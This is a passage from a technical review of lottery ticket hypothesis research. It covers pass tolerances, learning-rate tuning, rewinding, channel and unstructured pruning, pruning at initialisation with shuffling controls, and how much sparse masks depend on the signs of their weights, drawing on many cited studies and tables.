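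Some verdicts depend on the tolerance. At a learning rate of 0.01, ResNet-20 falls short by 0.9 points, so it fails with a tolerance of 0.5 points but would pass with a tolerance of 1 point. MobileNet-v1 is borderline because its gaps to the full network and to new weights are both about half a point.

An experimenter who picks the best of many results may also get a pass by luck. The five conditions need to hold at only one combination of learning rate and sparsity, so trying four rates at five sparsities gives twenty chances. Frankle and Carbin made such choices using 5,000 held-out training images and kept the test images for the final figures, which removes much of the problem. But they chose learning rates partly by how small the resulting tickets were, which favours recipes that make the hypothesis look good.

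Two networks with matching accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) studied systems that accept a classifier's confident answers and send the rest to a person. Kim set the confidence threshold so that the full network sent about 10% of images for review, then replaced the network with a ticket of similar accuracy without changing the threshold. Between 7% and 10% of the decisions to accept or review changed. If the review rate stayed at 10%, between a third and a half of the images sent for review would be different. Kim notes that such changes can't be attributed to sparsity alone, since two full networks trained from different starting weights may also disagree. The result is therefore a reason for caution about swapping networks in use, but has little bearing on whether a sparse network can learn.

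### One learning rate or several

In most lottery ticket experiments, the full network and the masked network train at the same rate. This isolates the effect of the mask, but it can handicap the masked network if its best rate is different. Ma and colleagues therefore made IMP masks for ResNet-20 at two rates and retrained each mask at four, all at 91.4% sparsity and from the original weights:

| Retraining rate | Mask made at 0.01 (full network 90.3%) | Mask made at 0.1 (full network 92.4%) |
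|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 87.5% | – |
| 0.005 | 89.7% | – |
| 0.01 | 89.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.05 | 87.9% | 86.6% |
| 0.1 | – | 87.3% |
| 0.15 | – | 86.7% |

Tuning the learning rate separately gained at most 0.3 points over the shared rate, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it doesn't change their findings. In the same table, when both masks were retrained at 0.01, the one made at 0.01 reached 89.4% and the one made at 0.1 reached only 85.3%. Lowering the rate after pruning doesn't make up for having made the mask at a high rate, so much of the effect must come from the choice of weights to keep.

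Tuning the learning rate matters more for some comparisons. One-shot masks made at a learning rate of 0.01 trained best at 0.05, where they reached 87.2%, 0.7 points behind IMP. At 0.005 they trailed by 4.4 points, so an experimenter who tested only that rate would greatly overestimate the benefit of repeated pruning. Testing too few rates can also underestimate the accuracy of a control with new weights, which is why Ma and colleagues allowed any rate for it. But in their main experiments each new rate also produced a new mask, so those results do not separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the mask.

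Other research also finds that sparse and dense networks need different training settings. *Learning Activation Functions for Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) reported a loss of about 7 points when a sparse VGG-16 was trained with settings chosen for the dense network. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) found that the best learning rate and initial weight scale shifted with sparsity in transformers, and proposed a way of rescaling the network that keeps both constant.

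Two papers from June 2026 give formulas for setting the learning rate of language models whose masks change during training. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) multiplies the dense network's learning rate by $1/d$, and *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the density. At a density of 12.5%, the first formula gives 8 times the dense rate and the second about 2.8 times. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trains random subsets of a language model's weights by reinforcement learning, and its training runs also needed higher learning rates at higher sparsity.

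Ma and colleagues saw the opposite on small image datasets, where pruned networks with residual connections did better at low learning rates. At 94.5% sparsity, ResNet-32 masks from IMP reached 92.9% accuracy at a rate of 0.01 and 91.4% at 0.1. With the residual connections removed, the two rates gave almost the same accuracy. No formula covers all these cases, so a sweep is the only safe way to find the rate. The sweep may need to test closely spaced values, since *SPRUNN* (2026), a pruning method from November, got its best accuracy from a pruned ResNet-20 at the unusual rate of 0.007.

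The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a sparse network can reach full accuracy, so a failure at one badly chosen learning rate is weak evidence against it. A test of this claim should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each network, with searches of equal size. Results at a shared rate are still worth reporting because they show the effect of changing only the mask or the starting weights.

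### Whether a rewound network should count

Ma and colleagues exclude rewinding to a later step from their main definition. In their view, the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns untrained weights, whereas rewinding is about how much early training the sparse network needs. *Find A Winning Sign* takes the same position, arguing that rewinding avoids the hard part of the problem by applying the mask to weights that have already been trained.

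They ran rewound versions of all 14 combinations, returning to epoch 8 of 160 on the smaller datasets and epoch 5 of 90 on ImageNet. Accuracy consistently improved. An appendix restates the five conditions for rewinding, with $\theta_k$ in place of $\theta_0$.

One practical objection to rewinding is that the first $k$ steps require enough memory to train the full network. This objection is weak because an experimenter has to train the full network anyway to make the mask. A stronger objection is that the hypothesis is about training from initialization, and a rewound network has already learned from the data.

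A test meant to find out when sparse training becomes possible has to include rewinding. Finding no winning tickets at step 0 shows only that these masks trained poorly from these starting weights, not that a sparse network has to train poorly. It is better to grade the step-0 and rewound versions separately and state the rewind step $k$ each time.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments still differ in both recipe and standard. Arora and Teuscher trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 160 epochs, which produces a strong full network. They then rewound to step 3,000, or epoch 7.5, almost exactly where Ma and colleagues restarted. Arora and Teuscher's results are therefore evidence about rewound tickets and don't show whether jackpots exist at step 0.

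Kuhn and colleagues reset the weights to their initial values and trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. They conclude that the hypothesis seems to hold for Bayesian networks, because pruning affects their accuracy much as it affects that of ordinary networks, though the pruned networks beat the full one at only a few densities. They set no numerical tolerance for a pass. They also record the highest test accuracy reached during a run, which can overstate the performance of a network whose accuracy fluctuates. With a lower learning rate and warmup, matching tickets appeared but the best accuracy was lower, so these tickets resemble a secondary prize.

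A third retest shows that a pruned network can fail the test even when the full network is weak. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the full network reached only 84.87%. At a density of 10%, the network with its original weights fell 1.15 points short of that, and new weights lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Results varied by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points between seeds, so both gaps are probably real. The original weights clearly helped, but the network is not a ticket of either grade by Ma and colleagues' tolerance.

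### What to report

Readers can judge a lottery ticket result, or regrade it by another standard, if the experimenter reports the following:

1. The full recipe for making the mask and for retraining it: optimiser, batch size, epochs, learning-rate schedule, warmup and restart step $k$. The full network's accuracy should appear beside the best that others have achieved with the same network and data.
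2. The learning rates tried for the full network, the original weights, the new weights and every other control, with equal effort on each. The experimenter should choose among them on held-out training images and also give the results at one shared rate.
3. The number of independently made masks, the number of new draws for each, and the spread of results across both. It should be clear whether accuracies come from the last epoch or from the best one.
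4. Every density tested, including the failures, and the density of each layer, with results for random masks and small dense networks of the same size.
5. The tolerance for matching the full network and the gap required over new weights, both fixed before the runs. The measured differences should come with their uncertainty, and any difference in training length should be explicit, since equal computation would allow a sparse network more epochs.

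## Masks that train equally well from new weights

A mask that trains as well from new random weights as from its original ones is not a winning ticket by Ma and colleagues' standard, but if it also matches the full network, it supports the stronger claim that the sparse structure can be trained on its own. It is less clear how much the mask itself contributes. The surviving connections may be in especially good places, or the network may just have a sensible number of weights in each layer, which an experimenter could copy or guess without keeping the mask.

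### Pruning whole channels

Structured pruning gives the clearest cases. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one *channel* of output. Channel pruning deletes whole filters, along with the next layer's weights for those channels.

Once the narrowed network has new random weights, it no longer matters which channels the mask kept. Suppose it kept 32 of a layer's 64 channels. All 64 filters read the same inputs, feed the same outputs and draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so any 32 of them are statistically identical to any other 32. The only information left from the mask is the number 32. (Residual shortcuts complicate this, because they tie particular channels in different layers together.)

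Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether these narrower networks need anything from the large network's training. They compared fine-tuning with training the same architecture from new random weights, on two budgets:

- *Scratch-E* gives the pruned network as many epochs as the full one.
- *Scratch-B* gives it as much computation, so a network that needs half the operations per image trains for twice as many epochs. On ImageNet, the number of epochs at most doubled.

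Filter norm pruning removes the filters with the smallest total absolute weight in each layer. Network Slimming learns a scaling factor for every channel and removes the channels with the smallest factors across the whole network.

| Network and dataset | Pruning method | Full network | Fine-tuned | New weights, equal epochs | New weights, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Filter norm | 93.63% | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
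| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Filter norm | 93.14% | 92.69% | 92.89% | 93.60% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Filter norm | 73.31% | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Network Slimming | 93.53% | 93.60% | 93.30% | 93.81% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | Network Slimming | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |

The differences for VGG-16 are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so new weights are not meaningfully better or worse there.

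The equal-computation budget allows the sparse network more training steps than the original lottery ticket hypothesis, which limits it to the number used for the full network. Pruned VGG-16 still matches the full network under that limit, while pruned ResNet-34, trained for the same number of epochs as the full network, ends about half a point below it.

Very small networks may need more epochs when trained from new weights. Liu and colleagues also tested ThiNet, a channel-pruning method that had cut VGG-16's computation on ImageNet by a factor of 15. Trained from new weights for as many epochs as the full network, the pruned network scored 14.4 points below it, compared with 11.6 points below after fine-tuning. Doubling the epochs removed this 2.8-point difference, and training still took only about a seventh of the full network's computation.

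### What the layer widths contribute

An experimenter who decides in advance to halve every layer can build the narrow network directly, without training the large one first. Network Slimming, however, takes its layer widths from a trained network. To test whether those widths are useful, Liu and colleagues compared them with uniform pruning, which removes the same share of channels from every layer. They trained both networks from new random weights.

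On VGG networks, the learned widths matched the accuracy of uniform ones while using a fifth as many weights. When Network Slimming removed 60% of VGG-16's channels, the second to sixth convolutional layers kept nearly all of theirs. The tenth, eleventh and twelfth shrank from 512 channels each to between 48 and 63, because VGG-16 has far more capacity than it needs in its late layers.

On some residual and densely connected networks, the learned widths were no better than uniform ones. Pruning had removed a similar share of each part of those networks, so the mask differed little from uniform pruning.

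The useful widths also transferred to another network and dataset. Liu and colleagues averaged the pattern of widths that pruning had found in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and used it to design versions of VGG-19 for CIFAR-100. These versions did much better than uniformly pruned ones, though sometimes slightly worse than those made by pruning VGG-19 itself.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* also reports this experiment with individually pruned weights. For each part of VGG-16, the researchers recorded how often pruning had kept each of the nine positions in a 3×3 filter, then built new sparse networks with the same frequencies. These performed about as well as the networks with the actual pruned masks, so the average frequencies captured most of what the exact connections contributed.

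### Individually pruned weights from a new start

Unstructured pruning gave Liu and colleagues more mixed results. They removed the smallest weights in the convolutional layers and again compared fine-tuning with new random weights:

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Full network | Fine-tuned | New weights, equal epochs | New weights, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.50% | 93.34% | 93.21% | 93.63% |
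| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95.04% | 92.35% | 91.23% | 91.55% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 60% | 73.37% | 73.63% | 71.50% | 73.42% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30% | 76.15% | 76.06% | 74.77% | 75.70% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

The clearest failure was ResNet-50 at 60% sparsity, where fine-tuning kept the full network's accuracy but training from new weights lost 1.2 points even with the longer schedule. VGG-16 lost 1.9 points when trained for the same number of epochs but recovered them with more training, so the size of the dataset can't be the only obstacle. Liu and colleagues suggest that very sparse networks may be harder to train, and that unstructured pruning changes the distribution of weights more than channel pruning does.

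They also compared new weights directly with winning tickets, using iterative and one-shot pruning. These are one-shot results on CIFAR-10:

| Network and sparsity | Learning rate | Full network | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
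| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

At the higher learning rate, the original weights gave no clear advantage. At the lower rate, they added 0.8 to 1.2 points of accuracy, but the full network was also less accurate than at the higher rate. Ma and colleagues later studied this pattern in detail. With channel pruning, the original weights didn't help at either rate.

A mask can reach about the same accuracy from its original weights as from new ones and still fail the test, because both results may fall short of the full network's accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.1, the pruned ResNet-50's accuracy differs by only 0.14 points between the two starts, but both results are more than 1.6 points below the full network's.

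Frankle and Carbin replied to these findings in the 2019 version of their paper. Their pruned VGG-19 also matched the full network when trained from new weights, at up to 80% sparsity. With further pruning, the starting weights mattered, as they did for the tickets at 98.5% sparsity. They hypothesise that a very large network can be pruned and trained from new weights without losing accuracy until pruning has removed its spare capacity, after which only a fortunate initialisation preserves accuracy.

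The idea is plausible, but 80% is too low a limit for VGG-19. Frankle and Carbin wrote that Liu and colleagues had no data beyond 80% sparsity, but the results above include VGG-19 at 95%. At that sparsity, new weights came within 0.3 points of the full network when trained for the same number of epochs, and matched it with more training. A VGG-19 with 20 million weights would still have about a million left at 95% sparsity, several times as many as an unpruned ResNet-20, but only 300,000 at 98.5%.

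### Whether fine-tuning had a fair trial

Liu and colleagues concluded that the trained weights left after channel pruning are usually not worth keeping. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, objected that their fine-tuned networks had been trained badly. On ImageNet, fine-tuning had lasted 20 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, a schedule that Liu and colleagues had taken from the original pruning method. Wang and colleagues tried others on one of the same pruned versions of ResNet-34:

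| Training after pruning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs at a constant 0.001 | 72.91% |
| Fine-tuning, 90 epochs at a constant 0.001 | 72.94% |
| Fine-tuning, 90 epochs, starting at 0.001 and decreasing | 73.88% |
| Fine-tuning, 90 epochs, starting at 0.01 and decreasing | 73.88% |
| New random weights, 120 epochs | 73.62% |

With a better schedule, fine-tuning overtook training from new weights. It also did better in 11 of 12 further comparisons on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at sparsities from 10% to 95%. The exception was ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, where new weights did better by more than three points.

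These ResNet-34 results suggest that the benefit came from lowering the learning rate during training, rather than from the larger rate that Wang and colleagues emphasise. Lowering the rate during training gained nearly a full point. Starting at 0.01 was no better than starting at 0.001, and extending the constant schedule from 20 to 90 epochs gained almost nothing.

Their explanation is that pruning damages how signals pass through the network. They measure this with the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small changes to the input, and deep networks train more easily when these factors are close to 1. Pruning made them smaller on average, and further training restored them.

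In a seven-layer network without nonlinear functions, the inherited weights could be a worse starting point than random ones. After Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the units in the pruned layers, 90 epochs of fine-tuning reached at most 87.8% accuracy on handwritten digits, while training from new weights reached 92.8%. Adjusting the inherited weights to restore the signal raised the fine-tuned accuracy to 92.8%. The adjustment was less reliable in networks with nonlinear functions, so the lost signal only partly explains what happens in practical networks.

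A follow-up, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), finds that the argument against keeping the trained weights fails if the comparison allows a larger learning rate for fine-tuning, and mostly holds otherwise.

This dispute matters more for compression than for the lottery ticket test. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, the pruned ResNet-34 reached 73.62% with new weights, above the full network's 73.23%. The narrower architecture could learn from scratch, although it had 120 epochs to do so, and better fine-tuning doesn't change that.

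### Choosing the mask before training

If a mask doesn't need particular weights, it might be possible to find it without training the full network. Several methods try to do this by scoring the weights of an untrained network. In the formulas below, $w$ is the list of initial weights, $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and $z$ is the list of scores.

**SNIP** scores each weight with $z = |g \odot w|$ and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly with the weight. SNIP needs one sample of training data and prunes in a single step.

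**GraSP** is designed to keep the gradient $g$ large so that the sparse network can learn quickly. It scores each weight by $z = -w \odot Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. Removing a weight with a high score should enlarge the gradient, so GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores.

**SynFlow** uses no training data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input made entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs to get a number $R$. Each weight's score is $z = |\frac{\partial R}{\partial w} \odot w|$. SynFlow removes the lowest-scoring weights over 100 rounds, recalculating the scores each round.

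In a small invented network, one input reaches one output by two paths, each through a linear hidden unit. The weights are 0.5 and 0.4 on the first path, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the second. SynFlow scores each weight by the product of the sizes of the two weights on its path, so both weights on the first path score 0.20 and both on the second score 0.09. Pruning by magnitude would remove the 0.1 weight and keep the 0.9 weight, which would then have no signal to pass on.

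To calculate SNIP's scores, suppose the input is 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The network outputs 0.29. SNIP scores each weight on the first path at 0.142 and each on the second at 0.064. Removing the 0.5 weight would raise the loss by 0.162, so its score is a fairly good estimate of the effect of removing that weight alone. Removing the 0.4 weight as well would not raise the loss any further, because the path is already broken, but adding the two scores would predict a further rise of 0.142.

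### What survives shuffling

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle and colleagues tested these methods and a fourth, which removes the smallest initial weights. They used two networks on CIFAR-10, one on Tiny-ImageNet and one on ImageNet. All four generally beat random pruning but fell short of magnitude pruning done after training.

Some of the masks still preserved accuracy at high sparsity. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 kept its full accuracy at up to 89.3% sparsity with SNIP, compared with 20% for random pruning and 96.5% for magnitude pruning after training.

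Frankle and colleagues then drew new weights for the masks, and accuracy stayed the same. It also stayed the same or improved when they shuffled each mask within its layers. Without any training, SNIP had found a good density for each layer of ResNet-18, but random connections at those densities worked just as well as the ones it chose. The first test alone could not have shown this, because drawing new weights leaves the connections unchanged.

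Masks made after training, by contrast, lost accuracy when they were shuffled or given new weights. To find out whether the methods or the timing caused this difference, Frankle and colleagues applied the same scores after some training. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all became more accurate when they used later weights, and their masks became more sensitive to shuffling and new weights. Random pruning did not improve when delayed. These scores can therefore identify useful individual connections, but apparently only after training has given the weights some structure.

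It may seem odd that magnitude pruning does better than chance on random weights. The reason is that different layers start with different spreads of values. If layer $l$ draws its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and pruning removes every weight smaller in size than a threshold $t$, the layer's density will be about

$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma_l}\right)\right),$$

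where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $x$. With Lenet's standard deviations of about 0.04 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last, a threshold of 0.1 would keep about 1% of the first layer and 44% of the last. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, the densities evened out and magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

Shuffling improved some SynFlow masks at very high sparsity because SynFlow tends to delete whole channels. In the tiny network, removing either weight on a path reduces the other's score to zero, so SynFlow prunes the second soon after the first. On VGG-16, at the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training kept full accuracy, SynFlow had emptied 52% of the channels, compared with 11% for SNIP. Shuffling spread the remaining connections across the channels and left almost no channel empty.

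Another check was to reverse the scores and keep the weights that each method ranked as least important. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, as it should if their scores are useful. GraSP was equally accurate with its ranking reversed, so its accuracy can't be evidence that preserving the gradient helps a sparse network learn.

### Random tickets

If only the layer densities matter, an experimenter should be able to set them by hand and choose the connections at random without losing accuracy. Su, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020), calling the resulting networks *random tickets*. With suitable densities, random tickets matched the accuracy of SNIP, GraSP and one-shot lottery tickets. This is stronger evidence than the results from shuffling an existing mask, because even the densities didn't come from the method under test.

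They also gave the pruning methods corrupted training data and found that the methods used little of the information in the data. Learning rate rewinding was an exception, since its results depended on both the data and which connections survived. It starts from trained weights, so this agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that the choice of individual connections becomes useful after some training.

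In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Sahib Singh and Rosanne Liu looked for an explanation by comparing the distribution of weights in each layer before and after each change. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving values along the number line. For SNIP on Lenet, drawing new weights produced a distance of 0.0084 and shuffling the mask produced 0.0083, while random pruning of the whole network produced 0.0437. The pattern was similar for the other methods and for ResNet-20.

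These measurements fit the layer-density explanation but add little to it. Shuffling and new weights both keep each layer's density, and both take their values from the original initial distribution or the initial weights, so a large change in accuracy would be surprising. A stronger test would be to change the distribution, keep the densities fixed, and check whether accuracy falls. Singh and Liu present their result as a first step rather than a full explanation.

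Masks made after training can also train equally well from new weights, as Kuhn and colleagues' iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) masks did on ResNet-18 and VGG-11. Their networks restarted from initial values, whereas Frankle and colleagues' networks kept trained weights that matched the mask. This may explain why only Frankle and colleagues' networks did much worse with new weights.

### A search that depends on individual connections

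Arora and Teuscher ran the same kinds of checks on Concrete Ticket Search, their 2025 method for learning the whole mask together. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs.

Shuffling within each layer, using new weights, and keeping the connections that the search ranked least useful all reduced accuracy. The losses were largest at high sparsity.

The layer densities were similar to those of SynFlow and of IMP with rewinding, so Arora and Teuscher attribute the method's advantage to the individual connections it keeps. They compare several methods on ResNet-20 at a density of 1.44%:

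| Method | Weights used to choose the mask | Depends on individual connections or weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | Untrained | No | 62.59% |
| SNIP | Untrained | No | 67.73% |
| SynFlow | Untrained | No | 70.18% |
| Gem-Miner | Untrained | Yes | 77.89% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | From step 3,000 | Yes | 80.26% |
| IMP with rewinding | Fully trained, then rewound to step 3,000 | Yes | 80.90% |

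Part of the lead held by Concrete Ticket Search must come from its 3,000 steps of ordinary training, which SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow didn't have. Gem-Miner suggests that this head start isn't the whole story. It also learns a mask as a whole, but from untrained weights, and it beat SynFlow by almost eight points. (Its developers tuned the training settings extensively, so the comparison isn't exact.)

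The same sensitivity makes these masks better than a list of densities but worse as independent architectures. The exact positions in a mask would be valuable by themselves if the mask kept full accuracy with new weights but lost it when shuffled. None of the experiments above clearly shows a mask that does both.

### The control that has to accompany a pass

When a mask trains equally well from new weights, the experimenter should also test a layerwise-shuffled version, which keeps each layer's density but randomizes which weights remain. If the shuffled mask does equally well, the experimenter has found useful layer densities and should report that. For VGG-16, those are 13 numbers, one per convolutional layer, instead of a mask with millions of entries.

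If shuffling lowers accuracy, the mask contains useful information that shuffling removes, but that information could still be simpler than a list of exact connections. Liu and colleagues' averages for positions within a filter are one example. An experimenter can test for such patterns with a more limited shuffle, such as one that moves connections between filters but keeps their positions within the 3×3 grid.

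Channel pruning needs a different comparison, because in a plain network it doesn't matter which channels are kept in each layer once the weights are new, only how many. The pruned network should instead be compared with one that has the same total number of weights but uniformly narrowed layers. Uniform narrowing did much worse than pruning on the VGG networks, so the pruned widths were worth finding there, but it did just as well on several residual networks, where pruning was unnecessary.

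## Fitting a mask to new weights by sign or by reordering

When a mask trains well from its original weights but poorly from new ones, the original weights must contain something the mask depends on. Some researchers have looked for it by keeping each weight's original sign and replacing its size, and others by keeping the new weights and rearranging the mask to fit them.

### Keeping only the signs

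In 2019, Zhou and colleagues made IMP masks for Lenet, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, then replaced the initial values of the surviving weights in three ways. They ran each version with and without the original signs. In the four-weight example, where the masked network started from (0.2, 0, 0, −0.3), the replacements might look like this:

| Replacement | Signs left to chance | Original signs kept |
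|---|---|---|
| New random values | (−0.3, 0, 0, 0.1) | (0.3, 0, 0, −0.1) |
| Surviving values, reshuffled within the layer | (−0.3, 0, 0, 0.2) | (0.3, 0, 0, −0.2) |
| The same size for every weight | (−0.25, 0, 0, −0.25) | (0.25, 0, 0, −0.25) |

In the last row, the size is the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights, which the example takes to be 0.25.

With random signs, none of the three versions trained as well as the original ticket. Keeping the original signs improved all three, and the constant-size version then did about as well as the original weights. So on these small networks, the mask needed only the original sign of each surviving weight. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training works from almost any starting values if the signs are right, but that weights have difficulty crossing zero.

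This would help explain why Frankle and Carbin's tickets kept part of their advantage even under heavy noise. Adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the initial weights flips the signs of about 40% of randomly drawn weights, while replacing the weights entirely would flip 50%.

The signs in the 2019 experiment came from initialisation, but IMP had chosen the mask by training from those signs, so the mask was still fitted to them. The result shows that the mask needs much less information from its original weights, but it doesn't show that the mask can be trained without any.

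### Signs in a deeper network

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle and colleagues found that signs alone were not enough for ResNet-20. They combined the weight signs from one training step with the magnitudes from another, then trained the masked network from those weights.

Combining the signs from step 500 with the initial sizes did no better than using the initial weights. Combining the sizes from step 500 with the initial signs did substantially better, though not as well as the complete step-500 weights. At step 2,000, the two combinations performed about equally, and both did worse than the complete weights. Only 9% of the signs changed between steps 500 and 2,000, so a fairly small number of sign changes seems to matter a lot.

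The step-500 comparison is slightly biased against signs, because replacing the sizes moved the weights further than replacing the signs did. But the difference in distance was modest, and of all the experiments, distance predicted accuracy least well in those with these mixtures.

The role of signs was clearer in the shuffling experiments. Shuffling all the weights within a layer had removed the benefit of early training, but when Frankle and colleagues shuffled the weights from step 2,000 only among those with the same sign, the network kept much of that benefit.

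### How a wrong sign can stop a sparse network learning

Gadhikar and Burkholz analysed a case small enough to solve exactly. A network with one hidden unit, $a\max(0, wx)$, is trained to learn the function $\max(0, x)$. The weights $a$ and $w$ start with equal size and random signs.

Of the four sign combinations, training succeeds only when both weights start positive. If $w$ starts negative, the unit responds only to negative inputs, for which the correct output is zero, so training shrinks the unit's response instead of making $w$ positive. If $a$ starts negative and $w$ positive, both weights shrink towards zero, where the gradient vanishes.

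If the unit also has several inputs that are irrelevant to the answer, they make it respond to some examples where the relevant input is positive, even when the weight on that input is negative. Training can therefore turn the weight positive. After magnitude pruning removes the irrelevant inputs, IMP resets the relevant weight to its original negative value and the pruned unit fails, while learning rate rewinding keeps the corrected sign and succeeds. The output weight $a$ can't change sign under either method, so learning rate rewinding fails half the time and IMP three quarters of the time. Simulations with ten inputs, pruned to one, gave the same pattern.

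Gadhikar and Burkholz found that signs behaved similarly in residual networks, where their version of IMP restored weights from early in training. Under learning rate rewinding, signs mostly settled in the first few pruning rounds, while the network still had many connections. Under IMP, they kept flipping from one round to the next. When Gadhikar and Burkholz gave IMP the mask and learned signs from learning rate rewinding, but still reset the sizes of the weights in every round, it matched the accuracy of learning rate rewinding on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

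Those signs came from trained weights, unlike the signs Zhou and colleagues used. A network that starts with trained signs keeps some of what the denser network learned, even if the magnitudes of its weights are untrained.

### Learned signs on new random weights

*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the useful information lies in the learned signs. It uses masks from three methods that find the mask and the weights together. AC/DC alternates between training the full network and training a sparse one. RigL keeps the network sparse but regularly replaces some connections, using the gradients of missing connections to choose which to add. STR learns a threshold below which weights become zero.

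They took the final masks for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 90% sparsity, and trained them again from different starting weights:

| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RigL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the method's own result) | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
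| Random signs and sizes | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |

Learned signs recovered all of the accuracy lost by drawing new weights, while learned sizes recovered almost none. Signs from epoch 10 of 100 already gave most of the benefit. Gadhikar and colleagues report a remaining loss of about 1%, which is right for two of the masks, but the STR mask lost 2 points.

About half of the signs had changed between initialisation and the end of training, as many as would differ by chance, so the useful signs must have come from training. In the small networks studied in 2019, however, the initial signs were good enough.

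### Normalisation parameters

*Find A Winning Sign* found that learned signs could fail for a reason unrelated to the connections. Many networks contain *normalisation layers*, which rescale the activations (the units' outputs) and then apply a trainable multiplier and offset. The multiplier starts at 1 and almost always stays positive, so its useful information is in its size rather than its sign.

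The researchers made masks by learning rate rewinding, then gave the surviving weights new random magnitudes but kept their learned signs. On CIFAR-100, this worked no better than random signs when they also reset the normalisation parameters. When they kept the trained normalisation parameters, the networks performed about as well as the ones the signs came from. This may also explain why signs helped ResNet-20 so little in 2020.

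Keeping trained parameters weakens the result as evidence about starting from scratch, so the researchers developed a version of learning rate rewinding that avoids it, called AWS. At every forward pass while making the mask, AWS mixes the current normalisation parameters $\psi$ with their initial values:

$$\psi_\alpha = \alpha\,\psi + (1-\alpha)\,\psi_{\text{init}}, \qquad \alpha \text{ drawn uniformly from } [0, 1].$$

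The network thus learns signs that work for a whole range of normalisation parameters, including the initial ones. The mask and signs can then go onto a completely new random network, which trains in the ordinary way. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Density | Full network | Learning rate rewinding | New weights with its signs | New weights with AWS signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
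| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.3% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | 11% | 59.6% | 58.6% | 56.9% | 58.6% |

The AWS networks match the full ones in the first, third and last rows, using the 1.5-point tolerance that Ma and colleagues apply to ImageNet. ResNet-50 at 14% density narrowly misses, and MobileNetV2 at 21% falls well short.

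Signs may not account for the whole improvement. On the smaller datasets, the comparison includes the ordinary mask with random signs but not the AWS mask with random signs, so AWS may also have found better connections. The benefit of AWS also varies by network. On a VGG-11 with normalisation layers, the signs from ordinary learning rate rewinding already transferred well, and AWS added almost nothing.

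The ResNet-50 results also disagree with those in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, where learned signs recovered the full accuracy of the original sparse networks without any special training. The two papers used different pruning methods and recipes, and a difference in how they treated normalisation parameters could also matter.

### When signs settle, and whether a sparse network can find them

If the right signs are so useful, a sparse network might be able to find them for itself. Gadhikar and colleagues tried to help by replacing each weight $\theta$ with a product of two trainable numbers, $u \cdot v$, where $u^2 - v^2 = \beta$. In the limit of very small steps, $\theta$ then changes at

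$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sqrt{\theta^2 + \beta}\;\nabla L(\theta).$$

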